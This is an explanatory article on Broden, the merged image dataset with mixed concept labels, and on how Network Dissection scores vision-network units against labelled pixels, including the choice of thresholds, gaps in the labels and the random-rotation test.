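# Datasets with mixed concept labels for testing whether vision-network units match human concepts

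## What does it mean for a network unit to match a human concept?

Datasets with mixed concept labels are collections of images in which people, and sometimes software, have marked which pixels show a dog, a wheel, wood, stripes, a kitchen or the colour red. To examine a trained vision network, researchers run it on these images, record where in each image its internal units become active, and compare those places with the marked pixels. If a unit is active mainly where there are dogs, they call it a dog detector. The best-known of these datasets is Broden, which *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced along with the method of the same name.

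### One photograph, followed through a network

A convolutional neural network passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the values under the grid, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's final answers closer to the correct ones, but nobody specifies what an individual filter should respond to.

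In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network of this sort to name scenes, using 2.4 million photographs from 205 scene categories. When the network receives a photograph of a bedroom with a lamp on the bedside table, each of the 96 filters in the first layer produces a grid of 55 by 55 numbers, one for each position where the filter was applied. Pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrink the grids to 27 by 27 and later to 13 by 13. From the second layer on, the filters work on the previous layer's grids instead of pixels. The fifth layer has 256 filters, so it produces 256 grids of 13 by 13 numbers. After one more pooling step come two layers of 4,096 units, in which each unit gives a single number for the whole picture. The network then gives every scene category a score, and it classifies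 the photograph correctly if "bedroom" has the highest.

A unit is one channel of a layer: the output of one filter, with one number at each position of the image. Many papers call it a neuron. The grid of numbers it produces for one picture is its activation map. (The word "unit" can stretch further. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, apply it to anything that returns a single number for an input, including weighted combinations of channels. Network Dissection keeps to single channels.)

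Suppose one of the 256 fifth-layer units gives values near zero over the bed, the wall and the window, and large values at three or four positions around the bedside table. The map is coarse because it covers the whole photograph with only 169 values, and each value depends on an area larger than the spot it represents. A position depends on a 19-by-19-pixel square after the first pooling step, and can in principle depend on a 195-by-195-pixel square after the last. Still, the large values are roughly where the lamp is. Before anyone calls this a lamp unit, they need to know whether it also gives large values for other lamps in other rooms, and low values when there is no lamp.

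### Naming units by eye

Before 2017, people judged whether a unit matched a human concept by collecting the images that activated it most and trying to say what those images had in common. Zhou and colleagues did this with some care. They wanted to know whether the inner units of their scene network picked out objects, even though its training labels named only scenes.

They first worked out which part of each picture drove a unit. For each of the images with the highest activations, they made about 5,000 copies, each with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels covered at a different place, and ran the copies through the network. A patch mattered if covering it changed the unit's value a great deal. They aligned these differences on the unit's strongest position and averaged them over many images to find the typical size and shape of the region the unit responds to. They then used this region to cut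 the relevant piece out of each picture.

Zhou and colleagues then showed the cut-out pieces to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each unit, a worker looked at the top 60 pieces, described their common theme in free words ("car", "blue", "vertical lines"), marked the pieces that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. As a check, they planted three images that the unit did not respond to, and workers could not submit their answers unless they rejected all three. The unit's precision was the share of pieces that fitted the theme. If 48 of the 60 showed lamps, for example, the precision was 80%, above the 75% they required to count a unit's theme in their summaries.

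This takes a lot of labour. The five convolutional layers of that fairly small network have 1,376 units, so getting a single worker's opinion on each would require them to look at 82,560 cut-out pieces. A network with a different design, or the same network after more training, needs a new round of evaluation. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that they moved away from human evaluation because it would not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a much deeper design that was then becoming standard.

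Arguably, a bigger problem than cost was that a worker who sees only the top images learns nothing about the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example of six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on only the first three. Someone who looks at those three can call it a "pet" unit or an "animal" unit, since both words fit every picture. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which the worker never sees, rule out "animal".

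In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) compared inspecting such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already expect, and noted that it is easy to pick the samples that look best. They added that a striking set of images encourages people to assume, without checking, that the images are typical of the unit and that the unit plays a well-defined role in the network's task.

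### Grading a unit against labelled pixels

Network Dissection replaced the worker's judgement with an automatic comparison. Bau, Zhou and colleagues treated each unit as a program for outlining a concept and scored its outline against pixels that annotators had already labelled. The scene network was never trained to outline anything, so the score measures how well its units do this as a by-product of its training.

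Comparing a unit with a human concept requires a concept, a mask and a set of images. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) gives a concept at least two roles: it applies to some things and not to others, and a person who has it can do certain things with it. He calls it a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. The datasets use "concept" more narrowly than ordinary speech or philosophy does, to mean a human word with labelled examples, so "lamp" means whatever the annotators marked as a lamp.

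Defining a word by its examples can leave its meaning ambiguous. Freiesleben describes this problem for another method that also relies on example images. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the examples of "basketball" serve equally well as examples of "orange".

A mask is the set of pixels in an image that carry a given label. In the bedroom photograph, the lamp mask covers only the shade and the stand. A probing dataset is the set of labelled images that researchers use to examine a trained network, usually different from the images it was trained on. The scene network's training photographs would be of little help here because each came with a single word, such as "bedroom", and no outlines.

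To test a unit, the researcher feeds the bedroom photograph to the network, enlarges the unit's 13 by 13 map to the size of the photograph, and keeps only the area where the values are unusually high for that unit. The researcher lays this area, the unit's outline, over the lamp mask, then over the masks for "bed", "wood" and "white", and repeats this for all the images and words in the dataset. The researcher measures the overlap with a ratio called intersection over union (the pixels that outline and mask share, divided by the pixels in either) and names the unit after the word with the highest ratio. The network doesn't need retraining, and testing a thousand extra units takes only more computer time. Bau and colleagues compare the approach to how neuroscientists characterise a living neuron by presenting known stimuli and recording when it fires.

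Scoring a unit against labeled masks also takes into account the pictures on which the unit doesn't respond. A unit that responds only to pets scores worse on "animal" than on "pet", because the masks for "animal" also include bears. The drawback is that the description must come from the words in the dataset, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker could write any phrase.

For that reason Bau and colleagues wanted words of many kinds, from plain colours up to whole places. Broden sorts its concepts into six types:

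| Concept type | What the word names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a whole thing | dog |
| Part | a piece of a thing | leg |
| Material | what a surface is made of | wood |
| Texture | a visual pattern, whatever carries it | striped |
| Scene | the kind of place the whole image shows | kitchen |
| Colour | a common colour name | red |

The types overlap in the picture. A single pixel on the bedside table can correctly have the labels "table", "table leg", "wood", "brown" and "bedroom".

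### Overlap, representation and use

When a researcher writes that some unit "is a lamp detector", the phrase can carry three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the unit's active area overlaps the lamp masks by a measured amount across these images. Anyone using the same network, images, masks and cut-off will compute the same number. Oikarinen and colleagues classify such descriptions as input-based because they specify which inputs make a unit active, not how its activity affects the output.

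People disagree about what it takes for the unit's activity to represent, or stand for, lamps. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sets out the range of views. In the loosest usage, common in machine learning, an internal state represents anything it reliably depends on. Strong overlap between the unit's activity and lamps comes close to being enough for that, but by this standard the same state represents many things at once. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a scrap of texture. Similarly, a lamp unit may respond to lamps, to pale cone shapes, or to bright spots next to beds, and these will largely coincide in a collection of bedroom photographs.

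The loose usage also doesn't define what would count as an error by the unit. If the unit becomes active on a white balloon, it may have mistaken the balloon for a lamp, or it may have correctly detected a pale round object. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that such errors be possible. It counts activity as a representation of a property only if one can alter the activity so that the network predictably takes an input to have the property when it does not. Overlap scores cannot distinguish the two interpretations of the balloon case, since they record it only as activity outside the lamp mask.

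The claim about use is that later layers use the unit's output to reach the network's answer. Baker and colleagues note that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour, so testing this claim requires intervening on the network. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ask whether a unit that is active on trees has a causal role or is only spuriously correlated with them. They force the unit's output to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how well the network still recognises each kind of scene.

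Even if the network became clearly worse at bedrooms without the lamp unit, the unit could signal warm indoor light just as well as lamps. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between finding that a component matters and explaining what it does. They see a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers first offered cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects, and only later asked separately what information the cells carry, how it is organised and whether other cells read it out.

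Freiesleben treats use as a condition of representation, though others separate the two. On his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or alters the concept's role in the prediction. This definition is reasonable, but it means that two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a unit "represents" lamps. Labelled datasets test overlap directly. Arguing that a unit represents a concept also requires considering what else could explain its activity, and an intervention is needed to argue that the network uses it.

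### Gaps and errors in the labels

An overlap score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. One limit is label coverage, which is how much of what the images show, and of what a network may have learned, has a label in the dataset. If a unit responds consistently to the folds in bedclothes but the dataset has no label for folds, the unit will score poorly on every concept, or middling on "bed". A low score alone therefore does not show that a unit is meaningless. Bau, Zhou and colleagues noted when they introduced the method that a unit matching a perfectly understandable concept will not score well if Broden lacks that concept.

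Annotation noise refers to labels that are wrong even though the dataset has a word for the concept. An annotator may overlook a second lamp in the corner of a bedroom, label a vase as a lamp, or draw a lamp's outline so loosely that it includes part of the wall. Two annotators may also label the same object differently, one as "lamp" and the other as "light". If the unit responds to the overlooked lamp, the calculation counts that correct response as false.

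Poor coverage and noise can be hard to tell apart from the dataset alone. If a pixel isn't marked as a lamp, there may be no lamp there, the annotator may have missed one, or the picture may come from a collection whose annotators were never asked to mark lamps.

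## How were differently labelled image collections merged into one dataset?

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden from five existing image collections, none of which covered all six concept types. Many of the pictures, for example, come from projects that did not label lamps. The researchers converted the collections' labels into a single list of English words and used a program to add a colour name for every pixel.

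### Five sources

ADE20K covers the most types of concept. Its annotators outlined the objects in each photograph, then the parts of those objects, and gave the whole photograph a scene name such as "kitchen". A part can have parts of its own, so ADE20K stores each level of parts in a separate map. One pixel can therefore belong to a cupboard, its door and the door's handle.

Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part both annotate photographs from an older collection, Pascal VOC 2010. The script for building Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with their paper, downloads the photographs once and then downloads both sets of annotations. Broden takes object labels from Pascal-Context and part labels from Pascal-Part, where a part name can be as specific as "left front cat leg".

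OpenSurfaces supplies materials such as fabric and paper. The Describable Textures Dataset supplies words for visual patterns, such as "chequered".

| Source | Scene | Object | Part | Material | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | yes | yes | yes | – | – | automatic |
| Pascal-Context | – | yes | – | – | – | automatic |
| Pascal-Part | – | – | yes | – | – | automatic |
| OpenSurfaces | – | – | – | yes | – | automatic |
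| Describable Textures | – | – | – | – | yes | automatic |

A bedside-table pixel that could correctly have five labels will not get all of them in Broden, because no source dataset provides all five. If the photograph comes from ADE20K, the pixel lacks "wood" because ADE20K has no material labels. If it comes from OpenSurfaces, the pixel gets only "wood" and "brown".

Some of these gaps were deliberate. The code for reading OpenSurfaces can extract object and scene names as well as materials, and it has a setting for which label types to pass on, but the published table of sources lists OpenSurfaces only under materials. According to a comment in the code, some OpenSurfaces pictures have no labels and should be left out.

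An empty cell in the grid does not mean that the concept is absent. For example, an ADE20K bedroom may be full of wooden furniture but have no "wood" label. The scoring step therefore skips pictures that have no label of the relevant type.

### One list of words

The sources also used different names for the same things. One used "aeroplane" where another used "airplane", and ADE20K often gives a class several names, such as "dog", "domestic dog" and "canis familiaris". Bau and colleagues wanted each class to correspond to one English word, so they merged classes that shared a synonym. Cats from ADE20K and cats from the Pascal photographs became one class, "cat".

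Merging classes that share any synonym can cause serious labelling errors, because synonym lists include loose and old-fashioned senses. "Wheel" can mean a bicycle, "machine" a car, "press" a closet and "throne" a toilet. If "wheel" counts as a name for bicycles, the bicycle and wheel classes are merged, and the wheels of every car and bus are labelled as bicycles.

The paper's remedy is a blacklist of 29 overly general synonyms. Bau and colleagues' code bars each word only as a name for one particular thing, so a blacklisted word can still appear in Broden as a name for something else. "Can" may not stand for a toilet, for example, but it is the preferred name for a tin can. For each class, the code puts the preferred names first, deletes the confusing ones, and removes duplicates. A comment in the code gives the example of flowerpots, which should not be called "pot" because they might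 be confused with other pots.

According to a comment in the code, the programmer reviewed candidate word pairs from ADE20K by hand and accepted those in which the more common word could replace the other without changing the meaning. "Pail" became "bucket", "spigot" became "faucet" and "shrub" became "bush". Most of the pairs are clearly synonyms, though "route" and "road" are a looser match. The released file also has at least one typo. It misspells "windowpane" as "windopane" in the entry meant to change that ADE20K label to "window", so the entry would never match. This may have done no harm if ADE20K lists "window" as another name for the same class.

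Bau and colleagues shortened Broden's list of labels in two further ways. They ignored words for position, such as "left" and "top", so "left arm" and "right arm" both became "arm". They also dropped any label with fewer than 10 pictures.

### From "left front cat leg" to three labels

Bau and colleagues illustrate the result with a black pixel from a Pascal photograph. The annotators of Pascal-Part had labelled the pixel "left front cat leg". Merging first removes the position words "left" and "front". The pixel then gets the object label "cat", shared with cats from the other sources, and the part label "leg", shared with other legs. Finally, the colour program adds the label "black".

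A pixel showing a cat in a Pascal image has no label for fur or for the room, because the Pascal sources don't include material or scene labels.

Merging also loses some detail. Suppose a unit were active only on the front legs of animals. The closest label available is "leg", which also covers hind legs and human legs, because the code shortens "person leg" to "leg" as well. If front legs made up a quarter of all the "leg" pixels, and the unit covered exactly that quarter, its intersection over union with "leg" would be only 0.25, even though it matched front legs perfectly. The trade still seems reasonable, because separate classes for every leg of every animal would each have had far fewer pictures, and many would probably have fallen below the minimum of 10.

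### Labels that cover the whole picture

Objects, parts and materials come with outlines. Scenes and textures do not, and Broden applies them to the full image.

Scene labels almost have to apply to the whole picture, because "kitchen" describes the place in the photograph and not a particular region of it. The code stores each picture's scene as a single number. Bau and colleagues released Broden in more than one size, and at 227 by 227 pixels the mask for "kitchen" covers all 51,529 pixels, including any that show a dog. Some ADE20K pictures have a placeholder instead of a real scene name, and the code treats their scenes as unlabelled.

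Broden applies each texture label to every pixel of a picture because its code receives the Describable Textures Dataset's labels as a list of one or more words for each picture, without outlines showing where each pattern appears. This works well if the pattern fills the frame. But if a photograph labelled "striped" shows a striped shirt on a plain chair, the chair is labelled striped too.

### Colours from a lookup table

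Colour is the only type of label that every picture in Broden has, and the only one assigned without a person looking at the pictures. A program chooses from eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow. It relies on earlier work by van de Weijer and colleagues, who used the colour names that accompany pictures on Google Images to estimate how probable each name is for any mixture of red, green and blue light.

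A digital picture records the red, green and blue light at each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. The program divides each number by 8 and drops the remainder, which leaves 32 levels per colour and 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 possible combinations. A table lists the most probable colour name for each combination. For example, pixel values of 200, 30 and 30 become 25, 3 and 3, and the pixel gets the name listed for that combination.

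This procedure is fast and perfectly consistent, which no team of annotators would be, but it discards information that a person would use. A turquoise pixel is labelled blue even if "blue" is only slightly more probable than "green". The program also labels each pixel separately, so the shaded side of a white lampshade may be labelled grey, although most people would call the whole lampshade white. A unit that responded to white things under any lighting would score lower as a result.

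The code can drop colours that cover very little of a picture, but the functions that read the five sources leave this option off. As a result, a few pink pixels are enough to add "pink" to a picture's labels.

### What the merged dataset contains

Bau and colleagues report these totals after merging:

| Concept type | Classes | Sources | Average pictures per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
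| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Generated | 59,250 |

The average colour appears in over 1,500 times as many pictures as the average scene. Scenes have the second-largest number of labels and the fewest examples per label, so a few odd photographs can change the score for "kitchen" much more than the score for "red".

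The averages also show how sparse the labels are. Each colour appears in 59,250 pictures on average, so Broden must contain at least that many. Each ADE20K photograph has at most one scene name, and 468 scene classes averaging 38 pictures each come to about 17,800 pictures, so fewer than a third of Broden's pictures have a scene label. The same calculation for textures gives about 6,600 labels. One picture can have several of these, so at most one picture in nine has a texture label. A researcher who tests a unit against "striped" therefore does not use most of the dataset.

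### 1,376 entries and 1,197 classes

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues describe testing a unit on 1,197 segmentation tasks, one for each concept. In the journal version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues also give the total as 1,197 classes, beside the same table, without explaining the difference.

A likely explanation is that some words belong to more than one type and the table counts them once under each. ADE20K uses a single list of names for objects and parts, so "door" can be an object in a photograph of a hallway and a part in a photograph of a car. The program that writes up the results looks up every type in which a label occurs and assigns the label to the one where it has the greatest coverage, which would be pointless if each label had only one type.

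Scenes and colours cannot account for the difference, because the code adds "-s" to every scene name and "-c" to every colour name, which keeps the colour orange apart from the fruit. The remaining 897 entries are objects, parts, materials and textures. For the total to be 1,197, 179 of these entries would have to be repeats, leaving 718 distinct words. That is plausible, since many of the 234 parts have names that also work for objects. However, this is an inference from how the program works, and the code's documentation doesn't confirm it.

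The overlap between types has a small effect on the results. The program adds up a word's pixels across all types, then reports the word under its main type. It could therefore count a unit that responded mostly to car doors as an object detector, if "door" covers more of the dataset as an object than as a part.

### Later revisions

Xiao and colleagues revised Broden in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018) to train a single network to recognise scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures together. Training needs more examples per class than testing does, so their version, Broden+, merges more of the near-duplicate labels, combines some materials that had few examples (concrete joins stone, for instance), and sets a higher minimum number of pictures for objects. It also maps ADE20K's scene names onto the 365 categories of Places, a large collection of scene photographs.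 These changes addressed the problem of having too few examples of rare classes, but each picture still had only the types of label that its source had supplied, so the training procedure had to work around the missing labels.

Massidda and Bacciu's *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* addressed a different weakness of Broden, its flat list of concepts. The list includes "cat" and "dog" but doesn't record that both are animals, so a unit that responds to both can be labelled with only one of the two names.

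Suppose the dataset contains 100 pixels of dog and 100 pixels of cat, and a unit is active on 50 of each. Its overlap with "dog" is 50 shared pixels out of the 150 in either area, or 0.33, and its score for "cat" is the same. A mask for "animal" would cover all 200 pixels, and the unit would be active on 100 of them, for a score of 0.5. "Animal" therefore describes the unit better, but the flat list doesn't include it.

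Massidda and Bacciu supplied the missing words by linking each of Broden's object labels to an entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and records which meanings are kinds of which others. A dog is a kind of canine, a cat is a kind of feline, both of these are carnivores, and carnivores are animals. If everything that counts as a cat also counts as an animal, then every pixel in a cat mask belongs in the animal mask too. The mask for a broad concept is therefore the union of the masks for the narrower ones beneath it, and a program can compute it for each picture without any new annotation. In this way 672 object labels became 1,177 concepts. (Broden's own table has 584 objects, and Massidda and Bacciu do not explain the difference.)

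In AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained here to classify scenes, the broader concepts made up more than half of those that matched some unit by intersection over union, even at low thresholds. Part of the gain is expected because a longer list gives each unit more chances to match something. But a broader concept does not always score higher than a narrower one. For one unit in ResNet-18, a small version of the ResNet design, "house" scored 0.098 and "building" only 0.031, although every house is a building. The "building" mask includes many pixels where that unit is not active, which lowers the score. Including both labels lets the comparison show that the narrower one fits better.

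The method builds broader masks from the original outlines drawn for narrower labels, so a sheep that annotators missed is also missing from the "animal" mask. Massidda and Bacciu linked only the object labels, leaving materials, textures, scenes and colours as separate lists. A photograph from OpenSurfaces still has no cat label, even if it shows a cat.

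## How is a unit scored against the labels?

The name Network Dissection gives a unit depends on two cut-offs that Bau and colleagues had to choose. The first is how high a value must be for the unit to count as active, and the second is how much overlap the unit needs to count as a detector.

### From activation maps to outlines

The researcher first runs the network on every picture in Broden and records the unit's activation maps. If each map has 13 by 13 values, 60,000 pictures give about 10 million values for that one unit.

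Bau and colleagues then set a threshold T for the unit so that only 0.5% of these values exceed it. In symbols,

P(a > T) = 0.005

where a is the unit's value at a position drawn at random from all the pictures. In this example, about 50,000 positions exceed T. That is less than one per picture on average, but the positions can be very unevenly spread. A lamp unit might have six in one bedroom and none in a hundred photographs of fields.

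Each unit needs its own T because different units produce values of different sizes. If one unit peaks at 5 and another at 200, a threshold that suits the first could make the second look active almost everywhere. When T is set so that a fixed share of positions is active, doubling all of a unit's values also doubles T and leaves the active positions the same. The drawback is that every unit is active on 0.5% of positions, however common or rare the thing it responds to. If a unit responds strongly to a very rare object, its active 0.5% will also include weaker responses to other things.

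Next, the researcher enlarges each map to the resolution of the masks. Bau and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between grid positions with weighted averages of the nearest values. They place each original value at the centre of its receptive field, the region of the picture that the value depends on. Zhou and colleagues caution that a unit may respond to something off-centre in that region, in which case the enlarged map is a few pixels out of place. The pixels where the enlarged map is at least T make up the unit's outline, M.

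Enlarging the map before applying the threshold gives stronger responses wider outlines. If two neighbouring positions have the values 10 and 0, the enlarged values fall steadily from 10 to 0, so with T at 6 the outline reaches 40% of the way to the second position. If the first value were 20, the outline would reach 70% of the way. *Net2Vec* (2018) describes a variant that applies the threshold to the small map first, so 10 and 20 both become "active" and produce the same outline.

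### Adding up the overlap

For a concept with mask L, the unit's score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The Σ signs add up the shared pixels (top) and the pixels in either area (bottom) over the pictures x.

The formula adds up the pixels from all pictures before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose a unit covers half of a 10,000-pixel dog in one picture and all of a 100-pixel dog in another, and is active nowhere else. Scored separately, the pictures would get 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75, but the formula gives 5,100 / 10,100, or 0.505. Activity in a picture without a dog also lowers the score, because the active pixels add to the denominator.

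The sums include only pictures that have at least one label of the concept's type. Without this rule, a unit that responded to striped shirts in ADE20K's photographs, where stripes aren't labeled, would score worse on "striped" because those pixels would count as errors.

An image counts towards a concept's score if it has labels of the same type as that concept, even if the concept itself isn't labelled. For example, a photograph of a kitchen with labelled cupboards and no labelled dog counts towards the "dog" score, because cupboards and dogs are both objects. Any activity the unit shows there lowers the score. A test for dogs should penalise that activity, provided the annotators would have labelled any dog present.

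However, the threshold T is set using the full dataset, so a unit can be active on far more than 0.5% of the pixels in pictures with texture labels and on far less elsewhere.

### Two ratios behind one score

A low IoU can mean that the unit is active on too many other things, or that it misses most of the concept. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, recommend reporting separate measures alongside IoU, and two of them tell these cases apart. If A is the number of active pixels, C the number of pixels with the label, and I the number that are both, then

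activation coverage = I / A

detection accuracy = I / C

The pixels in either area number A + C − I, because adding A and C counts the shared pixels twice. So IoU is I / (A + C − I), and dividing the top and bottom by I gives

IoU = 1 / (1/activation coverage + 1/detection accuracy − 1)

IoU can therefore never exceed the smaller of the two ratios. A unit that is active only on dogs, but on just 4% of the dog pixels, scores 0.04. It would get the same score if it covered every dog pixel but had 96% of its active area on other things. People would describe these two units very differently, since the first might detect dogs' noses and the second might respond to anything with fur.

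When the share of the active area that has the label equals the share of the labelled area that the unit covers, both shares are higher than the IoU. Each is 7.7% at an IoU of 0.04 and 46% at an IoU of 0.30.

### An example in which the smaller set of pictures wins

In a hypothetical dataset, some pictures have only object labels, others have both object and part labels, and none have only part labels. For a unit that responds to dogs, most strongly around the head, a researcher would score "dog" on every picture with object labels and "head" only on those that also have part labels.

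| | "dog" | "head" |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used | those with object labels | those with part labels |
| Active pixels | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Pixels with the label | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Shared pixels | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| Pixels in either | 118,000 | 41,000 |
| Activation coverage | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| IoU | 0.102 | 0.220 |

The unit gets the name "head", mainly because it covers 45% of the labelled head pixels and only 15% of the dog pixels. That seems sensible, but the "head" score is based on fewer pictures. It leaves out 20,000 of the unit's active pixels, which are in pictures without part labels.

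If the unit behaves the same way in those pictures, leaving them out does no harm. But suppose they contain another 40,000 pixels of heads that nobody labelled, and that the unit misses all of them. With complete labels, "head" would score 9,000 / (50,000 + 60,000 − 9,000), or 0.089, and the unit would get the name "dog" instead. The scores in the table would be the same in both cases. (Whether a score for a part is comparable with a score for an object at all is a separate problem.)

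### Counting detectors

A unit counts as a detector if its highest IoU exceeds 0.04. In the example, both "head" and "dog" pass, but Bau and colleagues keep only the top-ranked concept for each unit. They summarise a layer by counting the different concepts its units match, and call this number the layer's unique detectors.

Counting concepts instead of units prevents duplicates from inflating the total. Freiesleben notes that as many as 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", and together they add only one to the count. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which scores learned combinations of channels instead of single channels, 407 detectors in a ResNet-18 match only 269 different concepts.

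A layer with more units still has more chances to match something. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count of unique detectors may therefore favour large networks, so they also divide it by the number of units in the layer. Of the five network designs they compare, ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG, an older design, has the most per unit. Which network ranks as easier to interpret therefore depends on the measure.

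### How much depends on the 0.5%?

Zhou and colleagues chose a tight activation threshold to bring out what is specific to each unit. To test the effect of this choice, they relabelled the fifth-layer units of an AlexNet trained on scenes, varying the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5%, they found fewer object detectors because the small active areas missed some objects. With larger shares, more units got general labels such as colours and textures.

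For example, at a threshold of 0.5%, one unit matches paintings and another matches horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both is "brown". Both labels are correct for each unit, because each responds to brown things in general and most strongly to one kind. But a researcher who started with a looser threshold would have concluded that the network had two brown detectors, and might never have looked for horses.

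La Rosa and colleagues call the conventional threshold, which keeps only the top 0.5% of a unit's values, arbitrarily high. They divide a unit's non-zero values into several ranges, from weak to strong, and look for a separate description of each. In preliminary experiments, they found that several of these ranges affected the network's decisions, so a description of the top 0.5% covers only part of what the unit contributes. They also point out that a layer can look uninterpretable at its highest activations and interpretable at lower ones, or the reverse.

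Still, 0.5% is a reasonable choice for finding what a unit responds to most strongly. It is less suited to describing everything the unit does, though readers can easily take a name such as "horse" as a full description.

### How much depends on the 0.04?

Freiesleben calls the IoU cut-off surprisingly low and objects that Bau and colleagues do not explain it. He adds that even their best examples reach only about 0.30, which he describes as a match of 30%. That wording makes the best units sound somewhat worse than they are, because a unit with an IoU of 0.30 can cover 46% of a concept's pixels while 46% of its own active area falls on the concept. His complaint is fair for a unit that barely passes the 0.04 cut-off, since most people would not expect a "dog detector" to miss over 90% of the dog pixels and have over 90% of its active area elsewhere.

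The cut-off is still well above what random overlap would produce. If a unit's active area covered a random 0.5% of the pixels, its expected IoU with a concept of any size would be at most 0.005. A score of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the chance level for a single concept.

This comparison favors the method too much in two ways. First, activity in real photographs isn't random. A unit that responds to the lower middle of a picture will overlap many kinds of furniture without responding to any of them in particular. Second, the researcher compares the unit with 1,197 concepts and keeps the highest score, which may be high by chance, especially for concepts with few pictures. Net2Vec reduces this risk by choosing the best unit for each concept on one set of pictures and reporting its IoU on another. In their later study of individual units, Bau and colleagues also computed IoU on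 held-out pictures and kept the cut-off at 4%.

Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by saying that their qualitative results do not depend on it. They write that a different value changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but the order of the networks stays the same. They do not report the counts at other cut-offs, so readers cannot check how stable the order is or whether it holds for networks with similar counts.

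The claim is plausible and would justify using 0.04 for comparisons, but not treating it as the point where a unit starts to match a concept. La Rosa and colleagues applied Network Dissection to samples of 50 units from several networks and found average IoUs between 0.03 and 0.05. The cut-off is thus near the middle of the scores, so many units are likely to be just above or below it, and raising it to 0.05 could remove a large share of the detectors.

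Later researchers have mostly kept both numbers. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applied them to chest X-rays, with eight kinds of disease as the concepts, and argued that the comparison between models was what mattered. This argument assumes that the order of the models is stable for X-ray networks too, but Bau and colleagues tested only networks for ordinary pictures.

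### Would any mixture of units do as well?

With so many concepts to choose from, almost anything computed from a layer might match one of them. Bau and colleagues take as their default assumption an earlier finding that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. If it is correct, naming single units reveals little about how the network organises what it has learned. Their alternative hypothesis is that matches with human concepts are unusual, and that training tends to make them occur in single units.

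The test used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position in a picture, the layer's 256 units give 256 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones.

Suppose one unit gives 4 on dogs and 0 on windows, and a second gives 0 on dogs and 4 on windows. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first new unit is the sum of the old ones divided by √2, and the second is the old second minus the old first, divided by √2. A dog now gives 2.83 and −2.83, and a window gives 2.83 and 2.83. The first new unit has the same value for both, so it cannot distinguish dogs from windows. The rotation loses no information, though, because subtracting the second new value from the first and dividing by √2 recovers the first unit's original value, which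 is 4 for a dog.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer and ran Network Dissection on the new units. They found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original layer, and the number fell gradually as they increased the rotation. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The count dropped in both, but more in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

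The rotation does not affect how well the network can tell categories apart. If f(x) is the layer's original output and Q the rotation, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). Later layers can first apply the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, to recover f(x), so the network gives the same answer for every picture. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use rotated values without being given the reverse rotation. They retrained the later layers from scratch, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated values and 51.9% with the original ones.

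This shows that the number of concepts Network Dissection finds depends on which set of directions it tests. The rotated layer had the same number of units and was tested on the same pictures, with the same 1,197 concepts and two cut-offs, so the extra detectors in the original layer must come from how training arranged it. The experiment also shows that equally accurate networks can differ greatly in how well their units match human concepts.

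The 80% drop in unique detectors may overstate how much the overlap fell, because many scores lie close to the 0.04 cut-off and a moderate drop in overlap could push many units below it. The test also does not show that single units match concepts best, because it compares them only with random mixtures of units. A mixture chosen to match "dog" might well do better than any single unit.

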